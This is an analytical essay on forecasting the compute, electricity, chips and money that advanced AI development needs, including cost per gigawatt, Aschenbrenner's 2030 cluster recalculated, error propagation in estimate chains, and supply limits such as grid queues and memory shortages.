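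The amount of computing each worker uses is also rising quickly. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) estimated from OpenAI's chart that the median was near zero in February and about $150 in June. It therefore rose fourfold in roughly two months, even though falling token prices would have saved perhaps a third over that period. Willison guesses that researchers had just gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The chart doesn't show whether researchers ran more tasks or the model reasoned longer on each one, but either means more chips per researcher.

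A forecaster can account for longer reasoning by multiplying tokens per task by FLOP per token. If a model becomes five times smaller, as in Dean's forecast, but reasons ten times longer, each task takes twice as much computing. Computing needs also depend on how people set up their agents. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a developer whose 100 agents cost about $13,000 each per month, or about $3,000 each for the same number of agents with an optimised setup.

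### Monitoring, experiments and other missing compute

The formula covers only the chips that run the copies. Agents also use ordinary processors, or CPUs, to run code and coordinate their work. AMD says data centres for agents are moving toward one CPU per AI chip, compared with one for every four or eight when the work was mostly chatbots (Quartz, 2026). AMD sells CPUs and would benefit from this shift, but the direction is plausible.

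Monitoring the agents also takes computing power. Dean assumed that a model using a tenth as much computing power per token would check half of all tokens, which adds 5% to the computing being monitored. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI put the overhead at roughly 20% in August 2026, with large differences between workloads. At that rate, the 200,000 chips in the example would require another 40,000 for monitoring.

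Experiments are a much larger omission. Final training runs used a minority of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Epoch AI later found the same at MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending before listing on the stock market. Dean's split for 2024 therefore looks wrong, since he gave training runs 40% of all computing and experiments 4%. He probably also gave customers too little, at 30%, since Epoch estimates that OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 about equally between research and serving its products.

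If half of a developer's computing goes to research, and final training runs use less than half of that research computing, the whole fleet averages more than four times what the final runs use. A forecaster who counts only the chips for one training run will therefore greatly underestimate the fleet, even with a perfect estimate of the run.

These shares can also change within weeks. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week across the training workloads it analysed. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. Developers keep revising the split between uses, so last year's shares are a weak guide to what an automated researcher would get.

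For an automated researcher, experiments could easily use more computing power than the copies themselves. Dean keeps the copies at 6% of computing power because running more would leave too few chips to test their ideas, and he allots 35% to their experiments by late 2027. At that ratio, experiments would need nearly 1.2 million chips on top of the 200,000 that run the example's million copies.

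## From compute to chips, power and money

At Dean's assumed ratio of experiments to copies, the million automated researchers in the last example would use about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Converting those chips into power and cost takes two more coefficients, for which 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent and $41 billion per gigawatt are reasonable values for late 2026. The chips would then draw 1.4 gigawatts, and the installation would cost about $57 billion.

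Published figures for the cost of a gigawatt range from about $20 billion to $60 billion, mostly because people define both the cost and the gigawatt differently.

### From training compute to chips

The number of chips a training run needs depends on its physical training compute, its length, and the speed and utilisation of the chips. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a typical example. According to a 2024 Epoch AI report on whether training can keep growing until 2030, Meta used 16,000 H100s for 72 days to perform about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The chips could have performed 10²⁶ FLOP at full speed, so utilisation was about 40%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* uses the same figure for large training runs.

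A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits the developer uses for each number. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers. The term "H100-equivalent" has no standard definition. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* compares chips by their 16-bit speed in one table and by their fastest format elsewhere.

A longer training run needs fewer chips for the same amount of compute. The same study cites growth of 40% a year in the length of the largest runs, which would bring them to 16 months by 2030. Epoch AI, in a 2024 report, puts the growth at 20% a year for a broader group of models and doubts that runs will exceed a year, because developers will want to start again with better methods.

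The choice of number format and run length can affect the power estimate more than chip efficiency does. Epoch AI considered a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, 5,000 times the size of Llama's. Llama's cluster needed 27 megawatts, so simple scaling gives 135 gigawatts. Epoch then divided by 4 for more efficient chips, by 2 for 8-bit numbers and by 3 for a longer run, to get about 6 gigawatts. A developer who kept to 16-bit numbers and 72 days would need about 34 gigawatts for the same run on the same chips.

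### Watts per chip

An H100 draws 700 watts, but the server, network and cooling it needs also use power. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness cites 1,400 watts per H100 in total, and Epoch AI's 2024 report has 1,700. For the newer GB200 systems, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's power by 1.53 for the rest of the server, by 1.14 for switches and other computing equipment, and by 1.4 for cooling and electrical losses, which makes a combined multiplier of 2.44. The same multipliers give 1,709 watts for an H100, so a forecaster who used only the chip's rating would miss more than half of the power.

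Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to its computing equipment's power. The 1.4 is a PUE at peak load, which is the right figure for sizing a substation. An average suits estimates of the electricity bill better. In a separate model of yearly running costs, Epoch AI uses 1.14, because cooling takes less power on an average day, and assumes that the equipment draws 71% of its capacity on average.

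Forecasters can also confuse physical chips with H100-equivalents. *Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings Institution paper by Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), uses 142 kilowatts for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips and a PUE of 1.2, which gives about 2.4 kilowatts per chip. Each chip does roughly the work of 2.4 H100s, so this is about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. The gap between the two units grows with each generation. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading system of 2030 will have 2 million chips, equivalent to 20 million H100s, and draw 9 gigawatts. Multiplying the number of H100-equivalents by the power per physical chip would give 90 gigawatts instead.

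### What a gigawatt costs

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt. Computing equipment accounts for $5.6 billion, about two thirds of the total, the building for $2.2 billion, and extra power infrastructure for $0.4 billion. In his March 2026 draft, he reached the same $5.6 billion by assuming that AI chips would use 70% of the campus's capacity, at $40 million per megawatt. By September he was instead counting racks, about 1,170 of them at $4 million each, which account for $4.7 billion of that.

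Two other forecasts put a large future system at $200 billion, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes a 9-gigawatt system, while a forum commenter's 2025 estimate is for a 5-gigawatt training system in 2028. Dividing cost by power gives $22 billion per gigawatt for the first and $40 billion for the second. However, the $200 billion for the 9-gigawatt system covers only hardware. The facility would add about $90 billion, bringing the cost to $32 billion per gigawatt. This distinction is easily lost, as when PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* quotes a version of the forecast in which the system would "cost $200 billion".

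Estimates also differ in what they mean by a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, while Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion is per gigawatt of power for the whole facility. Per gigawatt of facility power, Epoch's figure is about $30 billion, so the two estimates are further apart than they look. Overhead accounts for more than half of the drop from $44 billion to $30 billion, since dividing $44 billion by Van Nieuwerburgh's PUE of 1.2 would give about $37 billion.

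Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026) reports a Bloomberg estimate of $30 billion for a 1-gigawatt site near Abilene, Texas. The brokerage Bernstein estimates $47 billion for a 1-gigawatt site with Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, according to 許's *建1GW AI資料中心要470億美元！伯恩斯坦揭露輝達Vera Rubin天價建置成本*. Bernstein's 3,557 racks at 220 kilowatts each draw only 783 megawatts, so the gigawatt must also cover cooling and other overhead. The table below puts these estimates on the same basis as far as possible, in billions of dollars per gigawatt of facility power.

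| Estimate | Computing equipment | Building, power and cooling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exame (Bloomberg's estimate for Abilene) | 17 | 13 | 30 |
| Epoch AI, typical large site in 2025 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, for 2030 | 22 | 10 | 32 |
| The 5-gigawatt system for 2028 | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | 28 | 13 | 41 |
| 許 (Bernstein's estimate for Vera Rubin) | 32 | 15 | 47 |

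When cost estimates use the same definitions, their figures for buildings are roughly the same, and most of the remaining difference is in computing equipment. Abilene's total may be low partly because Bloomberg's $17 billion is for "chips and servers" and might leave out some networking and storage.

Power supply is a small part of a data center's cost. MUFG's *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025) cites a McKinsey assumption of $2.2 billion to $3.2 billion per gigawatt for generation and transmission. Even at the top of that range, a developer that paid for its own supply would spend less than a tenth of the site's total cost on it. Electricity can therefore delay a project for years without adding much to its cost.

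Van Nieuwerburgh applies his cost per gigawatt to the pipeline of US projects. He estimates that developers will complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts later, and that they will spend $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032, or about 3.6% of GDP a year. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the 183 gigawatts account for $7.5 trillion, and the rest is presumably early spending on the later projects. In his March draft, he estimated 200 gigawatts and $8.2 trillion. His cost per gigawatt was the same in both drafts, so the increase in spending comes from which projects he counted and when. His calculation starts from what developers plan to build and uses no target capability.

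### Why the cost of a gigawatt changes

A coefficient that is right for 2026 may be wrong for 2030. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in June 2026 that a gigawatt had started at $20 billion to $30 billion, had reached $50 billion to $60 billion and would soon cost $80 billion to $100 billion, according to El Financiero's *¿Cuánto cuesta construir una 'fábrica de IA'?* (2026). In October he was still using $50 billion, as Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote* reports. These are round numbers from the man selling the equipment, but there is a good reason for the cost to rise:

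dollars per gigawatt = compute per gigawatt / compute per dollar

If chips improve faster per watt than per dollar, the equipment in each gigawatt of capacity costs more. Bernstein's figures show this. A Vera Rubin rack would do 3.5 times the computing of the current Blackwell rack. It would use about 1.5 times the power Van Nieuwerburgh gives for a GB300 rack, so compute per watt would rise about 2.3-fold.

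Compute per dollar would rise less. A Vera Rubin rack costs more than twice the $4 million that Van Nieuwerburgh gives for a GB300 rack, so a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing. A gigawatt of racks would then cost about 1.5 times as much as before. 許 writes that a Vera Rubin rack costs only about 14% more, which would mean a dollar buys three times as much computing. But that figure probably isn't a comparison with Blackwell, because 14% is also the difference between Bernstein's estimate of $9.1 million for a Vera Rubin rack and the $8 million that others quote.

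A forecaster has to take power and cost figures from the same generation of chips. Combining Vera Rubin's efficiency with Blackwell's cost per gigawatt would understate the cost of computing by about a third.

### Renting for one run and owning the cluster

Aschenbrenner objects to the often-quoted figure of $100 million for training GPT-4 because it covers only the cost of renting the chips for the length of the run. At his price of $1 an hour per chip, renting 25,000 A100s costs $60 million for 100 days and $440 million to $660 million for two to three years, which is how he gets to about $500 million for the cluster.

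The difference is larger for a modern cluster. In Epoch AI's model of running costs, a data centre with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year, including a yearly share of the construction cost. A 100-day run would therefore use $2.3 billion of its capacity, while building the data centre costs roughly $44 billion.

A small developer can pay for just the 100 days, because a cloud company can rent the chips to somebody else afterwards. A developer can't rent one of the largest clusters in the world this way, because nobody keeps one idle waiting for a customer, and the owner will want a commitment of several years before building it. The developer also needs the chips for experiments, failed runs and other models. The full construction cost is the right figure for a forecast of infrastructure investment, because somebody has to pay it before the run can start. The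 yearly cost is more useful for judging whether a developer can afford the cluster out of its revenue.

That yearly cost depends heavily on how long the chips stay in service. Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes three years, McKinsey four and Bernstein six. On Bernstein's assumption, depreciation is $7.9 billion a year, about six times the cost of electricity.

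The service life of equipment also affects total investment over long periods. Suppose an operator runs one gigawatt of capacity for 12 years in the same building, at Van Nieuwerburgh's cost figures and with constant equipment prices. If the equipment lasts six years, the operator buys two sets and spends $69 billion in total. If it lasts three years, the operator buys four sets and spends $125 billion. A forecast that multiplies gigawatts by $41 billion includes only the first set.

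Nvidia expects to sell several generations of equipment over 20 years for a campus in Ohio that OpenAI will use, at $150 billion to $200 billion per generation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Invests $1.5B In SB Energy For OpenAI Data Center*. The campus starts at 4.25 gigawatts and could grow to 8. Nvidia's equipment would cost $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt if its figure is for the smaller size, or $19 billion to $25 billion if it is for the larger.

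### The 2030 cluster recalculated

Aschenbrenner's largest cluster for 2030 has 100 million H100-equivalents, draws 100 gigawatts and costs over $1 trillion. He assumes 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent throughout, so he allows for no improvement in energy efficiency between 2022 and 2030, but he does assume that computing gets cheaper. His cost per gigawatt therefore falls from $50 billion in 2022 to $10 billion in 2030, while actual costs have stayed around $40 billion to $50 billion.

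Epoch AI's 2024 report found that the energy efficiency of chips used for training had improved by a factor of 1.28 a year since 2010. Over eight years that compounds to a factor of 7.2, so 100 million H100-equivalents would need about 14 gigawatts and, at $41 billion per gigawatt, cost about $570 billion. On this calculation, Aschenbrenner's power figure is seven times too high, but his cost is too high by a factor of less than two, because his low price per gigawatt partly offset the excess power. Correcting only the price would have made his cost forecast worse, since 100 gigawatts at $41 billion each would cost $4.1 trillion.

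The figure of 14 gigawatts is probably too low, though, because it starts from 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent in 2022, when an H100 with all its supporting equipment needed 1.4 to 1.7 kilowatts. Chips have only recently reached about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, so his ratio is about right for 2026. The rate of improvement is also uncertain. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that energy efficiency improved by a factor of 1.34 a year for whole systems, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 1.43, and Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives 1.4 for the leading chips.

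| Starting point | Yearly improvement | Power in 2030 | Cost at $41 billion per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilowatt in 2022 | 1.28 | 14 gigawatts | $570 billion |
| 1.7 kilowatts in 2022 | 1.28 | 24 gigawatts | $970 billion |
| 1.7 kilowatts in 2022 | 1.40 | 12 gigawatts | $470 billion |
| 1 kilowatt in 2026 | 1.28 | 37 gigawatts | $1.5 trillion |
| 1 kilowatt in 2026 | 1.40 | 26 gigawatts | $1.1 trillion |

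The last two rows seem the most realistic because they start from current hardware. In each row, Aschenbrenner's power figure is at least 2.7 times too high, and his $1 trillion cost is within about a factor of two of the recalculated cost. The assumption that the cost stays at $41 billion per gigawatt is doubtful, given what Bernstein expects of Vera Rubin. At Huang's $80 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt, even the 14-gigawatt cluster would cost $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion.

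His $1 trillion figure also doesn't quite follow from his own assumption. If a dollar buys 35% more computing each year, eight years of improvement would cut the cost from $5 trillion to about $450 billion. Six years would cut it to about $830 billion, so he may have counted improvements only from 2024, or allowed for the cost of the power plants he expected developers to build.

The site-level data suggest that computing has become cheaper more slowly than Aschenbrenner assumed. His baseline 2022 cluster cost $50,000 per H100-equivalent, and his assumed 35% annual gain in compute per dollar would have brought that down to about $15,000 by 2026. BGR's *How Much Does It Cost To Build A Data Center?* cites an Epoch estimate of $35.8 billion for Colossus 2. That is about $33,000 per H100-equivalent if the site has 1.1 million of them, or about $26,000 if it has the 1.4 million that Epoch once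 projected.

### How the errors combine

Aschenbrenner was lucky that his errors offset each other. A chain of five links, each uncertain by a factor of 2 at one standard deviation, shows what happens without such luck. For each link, there is about a two-thirds chance that the true value lies between half and twice the estimate. This is realistic for some inputs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that its hardware costs are within a factor of 3 of the truth in 90% of cases, which is almost the same uncertainty.

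When links multiply, their logarithms add. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the sum grows with the square root of the number of links, because some errors cancel. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either way, so for n links that are each uncertain by a factor s, the result is uncertain by a factor of

s^(1.645 × √n)

With s = 2 and n = 5, this factor is about 13, so if the chain's estimate is $100 billion, the 90% range is $8 billion to $1.3 trillion.

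Errors cancel less when they push the answer in the same direction. If chip design stalls, for instance, a given amount of computing will take more power and money than forecasters expect. The table shows the effect when the errors in every pair of links have the same correlation.

| Correlation between links | 90% range, as a factor either way |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 83 |
| 1 | 300 |

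Multiplying all the low ends together, and then all the high ends, also gives the range in the last row, which greatly overstates the uncertainty if the errors are independent. Correlation between errors can also narrow the range. More compute per watt tends to raise the cost per gigawatt, so errors in those two coefficients partly offset each other, as they did for Aschenbrenner.

A chain of single best guesses produces one number and hides all of this. Readers may also mistake that number for an average. In the example with independent errors, $100 billion is the median, so the true cost is equally likely to be higher or lower. But the cost can exceed the median by much more than it can fall below it, so the average is about $330 billion. A lender would also want to know that there is a 15% chance that the cost exceeds $500 billion.

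A forecaster can use a simulation to estimate how likely the cost is to pass any given threshold. The forecaster gives each coefficient a range of values and their probabilities, and a computer draws one value for each, multiplies them and repeats this thousands of times. The simulation can also include correlations and hard limits that the simple formula leaves out, such as a one-year maximum for training runs.

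Simulation also shows which input deserves more work. Suppose the required compute is uncertain by a factor of 10 at one standard deviation, the run length by 1.5, utilisation and cost per gigawatt by 1.3 each, and watts per chip by 1.2. If the errors are independent, the 90% interval for the cost extends a factor of about 50 either side of the median. Learning the exact values of the other four inputs would only reduce that factor to 44, while learning the required compute exactly would reduce it to 2.6.

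A simulation's output is only as good as the ranges the forecaster enters. Running Cotra's model more times would not have shown that her rate of algorithmic progress was far too low. A simulation also can't reveal a link the forecaster left out, such as the chips needed for experiments.

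## Whether it can be built by the date, and what announced plans show

A requirement chain may put a 2030 cluster at 26 gigawatts without giving any reason to think that someone could supply 26 gigawatts by 2030. For a feasibility test, the forecaster also has to estimate the supply, which for a training run is another product:

largest run = K × s × v × u × T

K is the combined peak speed of the world's working AI chips at that date, in FLOP per second. One developer controls a share s of them and can put a share v of its own chips on a single run. As before, u is utilisation and T is the length of the run in seconds. The capability passes if K × s × v × u × T exceeds its physical training compute. K is the hard term because a shortage of chips, power or anything else data centres need can limit it.

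### Four limits on a training run in 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. The largest training runs had reached about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and six more years of growth at that rate would bring them to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that would be feasible under each of four possible limits.

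| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across a network of US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips for training | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (unavoidable waiting during training) | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

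The power estimate comes mostly from subtraction. Epoch put US data-centre capacity at 40 gigawatts in 2024 and expected it to grow 15% a year, to about 90 gigawatts in 2030. Websites, cloud storage and other ordinary uses would take 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. If the best-supplied company got a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would have 8 gigawatts. Because AI gets whatever is left over, the estimate depends heavily on the growth rate. It falls to about 3 gigawatts if data centres grow 10% a year and rises to about 16 if they grow 20%.

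The study found plenty of silicon wafers but expected trouble with packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and with the production of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP takes almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer can get a fifth of the world's chips, the world needs about 100 million.

The data limit depends on how much text a model of a given size should read. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so if q is the number of training tokens per parameter,

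tokens needed = √(training compute × q / 6)

With q at 20, the usual rule, the 2030 run takes about 800 trillion tokens. Epoch estimated that the indexed web holds 500 trillion tokens of text and that images and video might triple the supply. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that the best q may be nearer 240 than 20 for models that use only a small part of their parameters on each token. The 2030 run would then take 2.8 quadrillion tokens, more than five times the text on the web. The higher q would also cut the largest run that a fixed amount of data can support to a twelfth of its size, which would lower the bottom of Epoch's range to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Developers can partly offset this by repeating the same text up to about five times. They can also have models write new training data, which Epoch left out of its range and thought might double the compute a run takes.

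Latency seems unlikely to limit training across multiple sites soon. Each update to a model has to finish before the next begins, so delays between sites limit how many updates a run can make. But even sites linked by an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre across the United States could synchronise in 110 milliseconds. That allows about 240 million updates in 300 days, enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

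Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power the first limit and chips the second. It left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. It took its supply figures largely from the growth forecasts of utilities and chipmakers. Epoch considers this cautious, since suppliers could build more if customers asked for more. But suppliers base their forecasts on what customers say they will buy, so inflated orders would lead Epoch to overestimate how much can be built.

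In 2025 Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the power industry, estimated in *Scaling Intelligence* that the largest training run of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. They started from compute growth of 4- to 5-fold a year and divided by the expected gains in energy efficiency and run length. The result is the power such a run would need, though it is easily mistaken for a forecast of supply. Epoch says it did not model supply limits in detail and isn't certain this growth is feasible, especially at the upper end. Based on Epoch's 2024 figures, a single site might support a 4-gigawatt run, but a 16-gigawatt run would need a network of sites.

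Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, also expects the trend to last until 2030 and names shortages of chips or energy among the likeliest reasons for it to break. One of its footnotes shows how much of the world's AI capacity a single training run could need. In 2025 a leading run occupied about 2.5% of that capacity, which the report expected to grow 2.3-fold a year. Training compute has grown faster than capacity, partly because runs have become longer, but Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer in 2025 and training compute still grew fourfold a year, one run would need about 40% of the world's capacity by 2030, the most Epoch AI thought a single company might control. If capacity instead grew 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the latest year, the share would be about 22%.

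### Supply so far

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is growth of 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

This result supports the 2024 study, which projected that the number of chips would grow 1.3- to 2-fold a year and their speed 1.44-fold, so that total computing power would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold. If the current pace holds, cumulative sales will pass the 100 million H100-equivalents in the second half of 2027. It is less certain that there will be enough power to run them. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the power needed for those 15 million at over 10 gigawatts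 in January 2026. At the same power per chip, 100 million would need about 70 gigawatts.

The record for computing at a single site has doubled every seven months, while Epoch AI finds that the record for power has doubled every ten. The ratio of computing to power has therefore grown about 1.4-fold a year, roughly as fast as leading chips become more energy-efficient. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It projected that the record would return to trend when the Cedar Rapids and Hyperion sites open around the end of 2027. Hyperion's 3.7 million H100-equivalents would still be about 30% below the trend line, though within its margin of error.

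Epoch also thinks new sites are more likely to open late than early. Hyperion may be an exception. In September 2025 Epoch gave its date as late 2029 or 2030, and nine months later it expected the site in January 2028, though the two dates may refer to different stages of the project.

Grid connections have been slow. In 2024 Epoch found that new US power plants waited five years on average to join the grid, transmission lines took about ten years, and transformers could take two. Tunguz, in *What if we run out of capacity*, quotes Nadella complaining in late 2025 that Microsoft might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". Microsoft lacked buildings with power ready to use, so a forecaster who counted its chips would have overstated its working capacity.

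Memory is also in short supply, a risk the 2024 study raised. ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Calls RAM In Home PCs 'Terrible' Amid Global Memory Shortage* (2026) reports that projects such as OpenAI's Stargate data centres have reserved much of the world's memory output for the next few years. VGC's *‘F***ing annoying’* (2026) says the shortage should worsen in 2027 and last until at least 2028. So far AI developers have mostly outbid other buyers, so the shortage has affected makers of phones and games consoles while AI capacity keeps growing.

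### Longer waits at larger scales

Larger projects also have longer lead times. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates what a developer must do at each level of investment.

| Investment in compute | What the developer needs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Its own chips | 6 months |
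| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | An upgraded chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Permits can add to these figures. Federal environmental reviews in the US took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch thinks they would be less of an obstacle in today's politics.

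Epoch argues that the pace of expansion depends on investors as much as on construction. Few investors would pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, so they fund perhaps a tenfold one and look at the returns before funding the next. Lead times grow by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in scale. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and at 2.2-fold growth a year it would reach a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Accounting for longer lead times, Epoch moves that date to about 2035.

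The size of this delay is doubtful. A trillion dollars is less than two factors of ten away, so one extra year for each would explain a delay of under two years. Epoch AI gets about five years because it lets the added waits accumulate, and near the end of the article it puts the added wait at eight months instead of a year. Spending also didn't slow in the first year. In November 2026, Epoch found that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. This is an early test, because much of the compute they were using in 2026 came from projects that began before the forecast.

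### How much later a capability would arrive

A forecaster can also run the test the other way, and ask how long a capability would be delayed if compute grew more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model for this. They assumed that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and that better methods come from experiments, which need compute as well. If growth means doublings per year, their model comes down to two equations:

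growth in time horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + growth in methods)

growth in methods = ρ × growth in experimental compute

They estimate γ at about 0.45, and cite earlier work at OpenAI's scale that puts ρ at about 0.95. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate g, the time horizon grows at γ × (1 + ρ) × g, or about 0.9g. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. The requirement chain described so far would predict a smaller effect, because it treats algorithmic progress as a fixed yearly factor that doesn't depend on the growth of compute.

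To check the first equation, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line over four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. They don't consider this evidence decisive, because it covers only two families and they inferred Qwen's time horizons from other benchmarks.

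One projection uses OpenAI's own spending forecast, under which compute grows on its past trend until about 2028 and more slowly after that. A model that completes one-month tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the past trend implies. A model that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend implies.

Distant milestones suffer more because more of the journey falls after the slowdown. Suppose growth drops to a fraction f of its old rate on some date, and the old trend would have reached the target r years after that date. Then

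delay = r × (1/f − 1)

If growth halves, the wait for a target doubles, so one that was five years away arrives five years late. The levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data would lengthen the delay further. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for it, the delay in reaching one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

The most debatable assumption is that experiments, not researchers, limit progress in methods. With human researchers added to the model, halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. AI researchers could matter much more because a developer might multiply their output without buying more chips, a possibility the model excludes. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note by Davidson, finds a good chance that a lack of compute would not stop such a process. METR's *Measuring AI Ability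 to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicts that limits on compute will slow the trend somewhat and that more work on methods will make up part of the loss. It also predicts that AI systems will automate much of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours, which would bring one-month tasks sooner.

Whitfill and colleagues call their scenario mainly illustrative. Its input is already out of date because OpenAI's plans changed at least twice in the following fourteen months.

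### Working around a shortage

Data centre developers can reply that they work around shortages rather than wait. If the grid is full, they can build a gas plant next to the data centre. Gas plants are quick to build, and Epoch found that the US added a net 250 gigawatts of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010. Epoch thought a developer who planned three to five years ahead could get far more power than utilities were forecasting. A gas plant still needs a pipeline, though, and the head of NextEra, the largest US utility, has named pipelines as a likely obstacle. Construction time also depends greatly on effort. xAI finished Colossus in 122 days, while a site like it normally takes one to two years.

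If no single site has enough power for a training run, a developer can split the run across several. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* says that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster and that Google did the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sites have to exchange updates, and a single large network switch would take about five seconds to send the updates for a model with 16 trillion parameters. That delay would cap a 300-day run at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Adding switches and fibre, which cost little compared with the chips, would raise the cap to between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. In June 2026, Epoch still described multi-campus clusters as uncommon and unproven at the largest scale.

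Because of these workarounds, objections like "the grid can't do it by 2030" are weak on their own. A memory shortage is harder to work around, because only a few companies make memory and a new factory takes years to build.

### One project, several places in the queue

Announced plans add up to far more capacity than any of these tests requires. In Britain, the queue of projects waiting to draw power from the grid grew from 41 to 125 gigawatts in under a year, while the country's peak demand is around 45. In Texas, large users have asked for about 474 gigawatts, where demand peaked at about 85 in the record summer of 2023. In 2025, Epoch AI thought AI might use a little over 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. At $41 billion per gigawatt, data centres to fill the Texas queue would cost $19 trillion.

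Much of this is the same demand counted more than once. A developer who wants one 1-gigawatt site may apply in four places and take whichever connects first, so the queues show 4 gigawatts. If every developer did this and half never raised the money, only an eighth of the queued capacity would come into use, or about 59 gigawatts in Texas. Both ratios are invented, and the true ones are hard to learn because developers have little reason to reveal their other applications. Longer waits can also lead developers to apply in more places, which lengthens the waits further. A queue that triples in a year may therefore be better evidence of a shortage of connections than of future data centres.

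Chip orders can overlap in the same way. Fakti's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that several chipmakers were planning their expansion around the same few customers. OpenAI has committed to 12 gigawatts of infrastructure by 2030. If three chipmakers each expect to supply half of that, they will build enough for 18 gigawatts. Altman also said that supply was still behind demand in the short term. The same month, he wrote that he had long argued for more memory production, which is compatible with his warning if memory is the bottleneck. The warning deserves some weight because OpenAI buys chips, and a buyer usually gains when its suppliers build too much.

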